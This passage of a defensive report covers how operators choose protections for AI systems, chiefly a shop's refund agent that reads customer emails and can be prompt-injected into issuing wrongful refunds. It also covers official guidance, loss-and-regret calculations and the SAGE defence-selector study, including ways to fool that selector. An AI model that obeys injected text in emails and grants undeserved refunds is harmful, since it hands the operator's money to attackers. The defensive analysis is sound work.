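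The shop can prevent the second problem by keeping its payment limits where the agent can't change them. The first is harder to prevent because the agent needs permission to issue refunds, and that permission also covers undeserved ones. Limiting the refund amount would reduce the loss from each mistake, but not the number of mistakes. The shop could also pay only after its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. This would take most decisions away from the model, but it would still have to decide what to do when a customer says a parcel never arrived.

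Fogel also discusses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these unless a person approves its actions. The refund agent has all three, since it looks up orders, reads customers' emails and replies to them. The shop could restrict the agent's replies to a few fixed templates, which would remove most of its ability to communicate with outsiders. Fogel considers both ideas helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

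Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also concede that if a company improves everything else, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. Their argument is therefore best read as advice about what to do first. The mail provider can't replace its scanner with outside measures, because people have to be able to receive files from strangers.

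### What the official guidance adds

Microsoft, NIST and OWASP broadly agree that operators should plan for some attacks to succeed. NIST warns that current measures don't fully protect against prompt injection, and suggests using several models with different permissions or letting a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces (Vassilev et al., 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires.

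Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists ten measures, including filters, Spotlighting, isolation, short-lived permissions and human approval of risky actions. It recommends combining several, chosen to suit the product, how people use it and the threat. It also notes drawbacks such as delay, false positives and the work of maintaining several layers. Microsoft (2025) describes a similar combination in its own products, where fixed rules block known ways of sending data out even if an injection succeeds.

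Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* gives the clearest advice on priorities. It divides a system into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and what users learn about it. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one that developers fully control. They should start each agent with no permissions, add only those it needs, and give it its own identity so that they can trace its actions. Ordinary code should decide when a person has to approve an action, because an attacker could manipulate the model into skipping the approval.

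This fits the evidence on isolation, where checks in ordinary software stopped attacks that had got past the model. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES, an isolation system based on that research, was available in the company's Agent Framework. However, Microsoft sells some of the tools it recommends.

NIST's more detailed guidance is not yet much help to the shop. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes plans to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".) When NIST updated the page in October 2026, it had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers classifiers like the mail scanner, but no draft for agents.

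None of this guidance includes a way to calculate whether a particular measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so the operator still has to choose which measures to adopt. A shop that adopted all ten of Microsoft's measures would also accept the drawbacks of all ten, and stacking defences can make a system refuse most harmless requests.

### From a long list to a short one

In the third step, the operator compares what each defence assumes about attackers with what the listed attackers can do. This requires only the threat model and a description of each defence. The mail provider can discard any defence that works only against small changes, but keep a monotone detector for attackers who buy their malware. The shop can discard a filter trained only to recognise dangerous content, but keep isolation if most refunds follow the same few steps.

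The operator should discard a defence only for a clear mismatch. If the match is doubtful, the defence goes on to the fourth step, an adaptive test of the complete system. The shop would run this test on a copy of its agent with the same instructions, tools and limits, but with no connection to real payments. It would test each remaining defence at more than one attack budget and put a large sample of honest emails through the same version. The test gives the attack success rates and the number of false alarms needed for the next step.

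### Comparing yearly losses

The expected yearly loss with a defence d is

L(d) = Σₐ nₐ · s(a, d) · hₐ + f(d) · c + r(d)

The sum runs over the kinds of attacker. For attackers of kind a, nₐ is the number of attempts a year, s(a, d) is the share of attempts that succeed against defence d, and hₐ is the harm from one success. f(d) is the number of false alarms, or of cases the system refers to staff, and c is the cost of handling one. r(d) is the running cost.

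The figures in this example are invented. A shop larger than the earlier one receives 1,000,000 emails a year. A successful opportunistic attack costs it $500 and a successful targeted attack costs $50,000. The shop has to choose between no added defence, a filter and isolation. Staff handle each email that the filter wrongly stops or that doesn't fit the isolated agent's plan, at a cost of $5 each.

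| Defence | Opportunistic attempts that succeed | Targeted attempts that succeed | False alarms or referrals | Running cost | Total of the other yearly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Filter | 0.5% | 80% | 5,000 × $5 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Isolation | 0.2% | 5% | 30,000 × $5 | $20,000 | $170,000 |

With 1,000 opportunistic and ten targeted attempts a year, the loss with the filter is

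1,000 × 0.005 × $500 + 10 × 0.8 × $50,000 + $35,000 = $437,500

The next table gives the losses for three possible numbers of attempts. Half a targeted attempt a year means one every two years. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss in the same row.

| Attempts a year | No defence | Filter | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opportunistic, 10 targeted | $475,000 (279,000) | $437,500 (241,500) | **$196,000** (0) |
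| 1,000 opportunistic, 0.5 targeted | **$47,500** (0) | $57,500 (10,000) | $172,250 (124,750) |
| 10,000 opportunistic, 0.5 targeted | $272,500 (192,500) | **$80,000** (0) | $181,250 (101,250) |
| Largest regret | $279,000 | $241,500 | **$124,750** |

Each choice is the cheapest in one of the three rows, although the success rates are the same in all of them. Even a perfect test of the defences would therefore not be enough to determine which option to choose.

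The shop can choose without knowing which row is right by minimising its largest regret. Under this rule it would choose isolation, which would never leave it more than $124,750 worse off than the best alternative. The rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which rows the table includes. Without the first row, the filter's largest regret would be $10,000 and the shop would choose the filter. An implausible row with large losses can also determine the choice.

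A shop willing to estimate probabilities can compare average losses instead. If the second and third rows are equally likely, isolation has the lowest average loss only when the first row's probability is above about 31%. At 10%, the average loss would be about $105,600 with the filter and $178,700 with isolation. Choosing isolation would then be like paying about $73,000 a year for insurance. That might be sensible for a shop that couldn't survive a loss of $437,500, but probably not for a large retailer.

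#### Which figures matter most

With 1,000 opportunistic attempts a year, having no defence is cheapest up to 2.5 targeted attempts, the filter is cheapest between 2.5 and about 3.6, and isolation is cheapest above that. The shop only has to judge which of these ranges it falls in, so it doesn't need to know every figure exactly.

Raff and colleagues recommend having experts label a random sample of inputs to help estimate how common attacks are. A sample of 3,000 emails would contain about three opportunistic attempts if there were 1,000 a year, and about 30 if there were 10,000, so the shop could easily tell the second row from the third. But even if it checked 100,000 emails, it would expect to find only one of ten targeted attempts, and might not recognise it. The choice between isolation and the cheaper options depends on the number of targeted attempts, so the shop has to make it by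 judgement, perhaps with the help of reports from similar shops.

The referral rate can matter as much as security. If isolation referred 1% of emails to staff instead of 3%, it would cost $100,000 less a year, and its loss in the third row would be $81,250, almost the same as the filter's. A shop with simple, uniform refunds might achieve a 1% rate, and it can measure the rate on old emails before buying anything.

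A measure outside the model can change which defence is best. Suppose a daily limit on refunds reduced the harm from a targeted success from $50,000 to $5,000. In the first row, the loss would then be $70,000 with the limit and no other defence, compared with $196,000 for isolation without the limit. These figures leave out the cost of the limit, which is the same whichever defence the shop adds. With the limit in place, the largest regrets would be $190,250 for no defence, $12,250 for the filter and $143,875 for isolation. The rule that favoured isolation would now favour the filter, which is a good reason to consider outside measures before comparing defences.

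### When attackers react

The table uses a fixed number of attempts, but attackers are likely to respond to the shop's choice of defence. On average, an opportunistic email causes $25 of wrongful refunds without a defence, $2.50 with the filter and $1 with isolation. If customers learn that the undefended agent readily grants refunds, attempts could rise from 1,000 a year to 10,000.

The loss without a defence would then rise from $47,500 to $272,500. A shop with the filter might still face only 1,000 attempts and lose $57,500. The filter would be the better choice even though it is the more expensive one in the second row. Comparing choices within a row, or calculating regret, is misleading here because the shop's choice helps determine which row it ends up in.

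Success rates can change too. In the third row, the filter stops being cheaper than isolation once opportunistic attempts succeed a little more than 2.5% of the time, five times the assumed rate. A single working email that spreads on a forum could raise the rate that far. Adaptive attacks often have much higher success rates than fixed ones, so a rate from a test that used only fixed attacks shouldn't go into the formula.

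A careful operator would estimate how many attacks to expect after installing each defence, then check how far the attacks' success rate could rise before another defence became cheaper. This requires more guesses, but they concern quantities that affect the choice. A full game-theoretic model of the attackers would also require estimates of their costs and alternatives, which the operator knows even less about.

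### Letting software choose for each input

If the best defence depends on the attack, a system could in principle choose a defence separately for each input. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SAGE* for intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for attacks in network traffic. They used nine kinds of adversarial attack and ten defences, including adversarial training, defensive distillation and feature squeezing.

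The SAGE system works in three stages. It first runs all ten defences on traffic records that the attacks have altered, and labels each record with the defence that handled it best. It then picks the most informative records so that it can learn from a fraction of the data. Finally, it trains a selector, an ordinary classifier that predicts which defence to use on a new record. Choosing and running one defence took about a millisecond per record, compared with 23–27 milliseconds for running all ten.

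The table shows F1 scores, in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. F1 combines the share of intrusions that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The "ideal choice" column shows the score if someone always picked the best defence with hindsight.

| Collection of traffic | No defence | Best single defence | SAGE | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.79 | 76.23 | 85.03 | 93.40 |
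| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.19 | 59.49 | 61.43 | 83.33 |
| X-IIoTID | 18.01 | 80.25 | 84.85 | 95.85 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.56 | 79.65 | 82.61 | 86.45 |

SAGE beat the best single defence on all four collections, by two to nine points. The 201% average improvement given in the paper's abstract comes from WUSTL-IIoT alone, where the average score rose by less than two points. Chen and colleagues calculated the percentage improvement for each of the nine attacks and averaged the results. Against the DeepFool attack, the score rose from 2.13 to 40.47, an improvement of 1,800% that accounts for nearly all of the average. SAGE did worse than the single defence against five of the nine attacks.

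The tests were also rather easy for the selector, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on the same traffic records, altered by different amounts. When they left an attack out of training, performance against that attack could fall sharply. On WUSTL-IIoT, the score for DeepFool fell from 36.24% to 0.99%. The average over all attacks fell much less, but an attacker can choose the one that works.

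Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at the selector. An attacker who knew about the selector could try to alter a record so that the selector chose a defence that the altered record would fool. If this worked reliably, having ten defences would be a disadvantage, because the attacker would only have to beat the weakest one for that record. Fooling both the selector and the defence may be harder than fooling either alone, but an adaptive test is needed to tell how much harder.

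Gmail's file-type classifier is a similar selector, and Google's researchers could misroute attachments without having to fool the specialised scanners. An operator who uses automatic selection should therefore test the selector as part of the defence. The selector also can't replace the earlier steps, because it chooses only among the defences it has and can't introduce a limit on refunds.

### When to test again

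NIST describes an evaluation as a measurement at one moment, which may change when somebody develops a new attack, the system collects more data or the model becomes more capable. It recommends continuing to evaluate a system after deployment. An operator can make this practical by deciding in advance which events will lead to another test. For the shop, these might be:

- The model's provider releases a new version, or the shop changes the agent's instructions, tools or payment limits.
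- The agent starts to accept photographs, explain its refusals or give attackers some other new input or feedback.
- Somebody publishes an attack on a similar agent, or a stronger model becomes available to attackers.
- A wrongful refund gets past a check that should have stopped it.
- The share of honest emails that the system delays or refers moves well away from the share in the last test.
- A random sample suggests that attempts have passed a point where another defence becomes cheaper. In the example, that is about 1,400 opportunistic attempts a year for a shop without a defence that expects one targeted attempt every two years.
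- A fixed period has passed, since attacks may change too gradually to set off any of the others.

There is little evidence on how often to retest a defence. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested got noticeably worse within nine months, so testing a filter every three months seems a reasonable starting point. A payment limit in ordinary software needs checking mainly when somebody changes the software.

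Some triggers require repeating only part of the procedure. If only the number of attempts has changed, the shop can put the new number into the formula and keep the success rates from its last test. If the model has changed, the shop has to measure those rates again. If the shop gives the agent a new power, such as changing delivery addresses, it should go back to the list of harms, because an attacker might now want the parcel instead of the refund.
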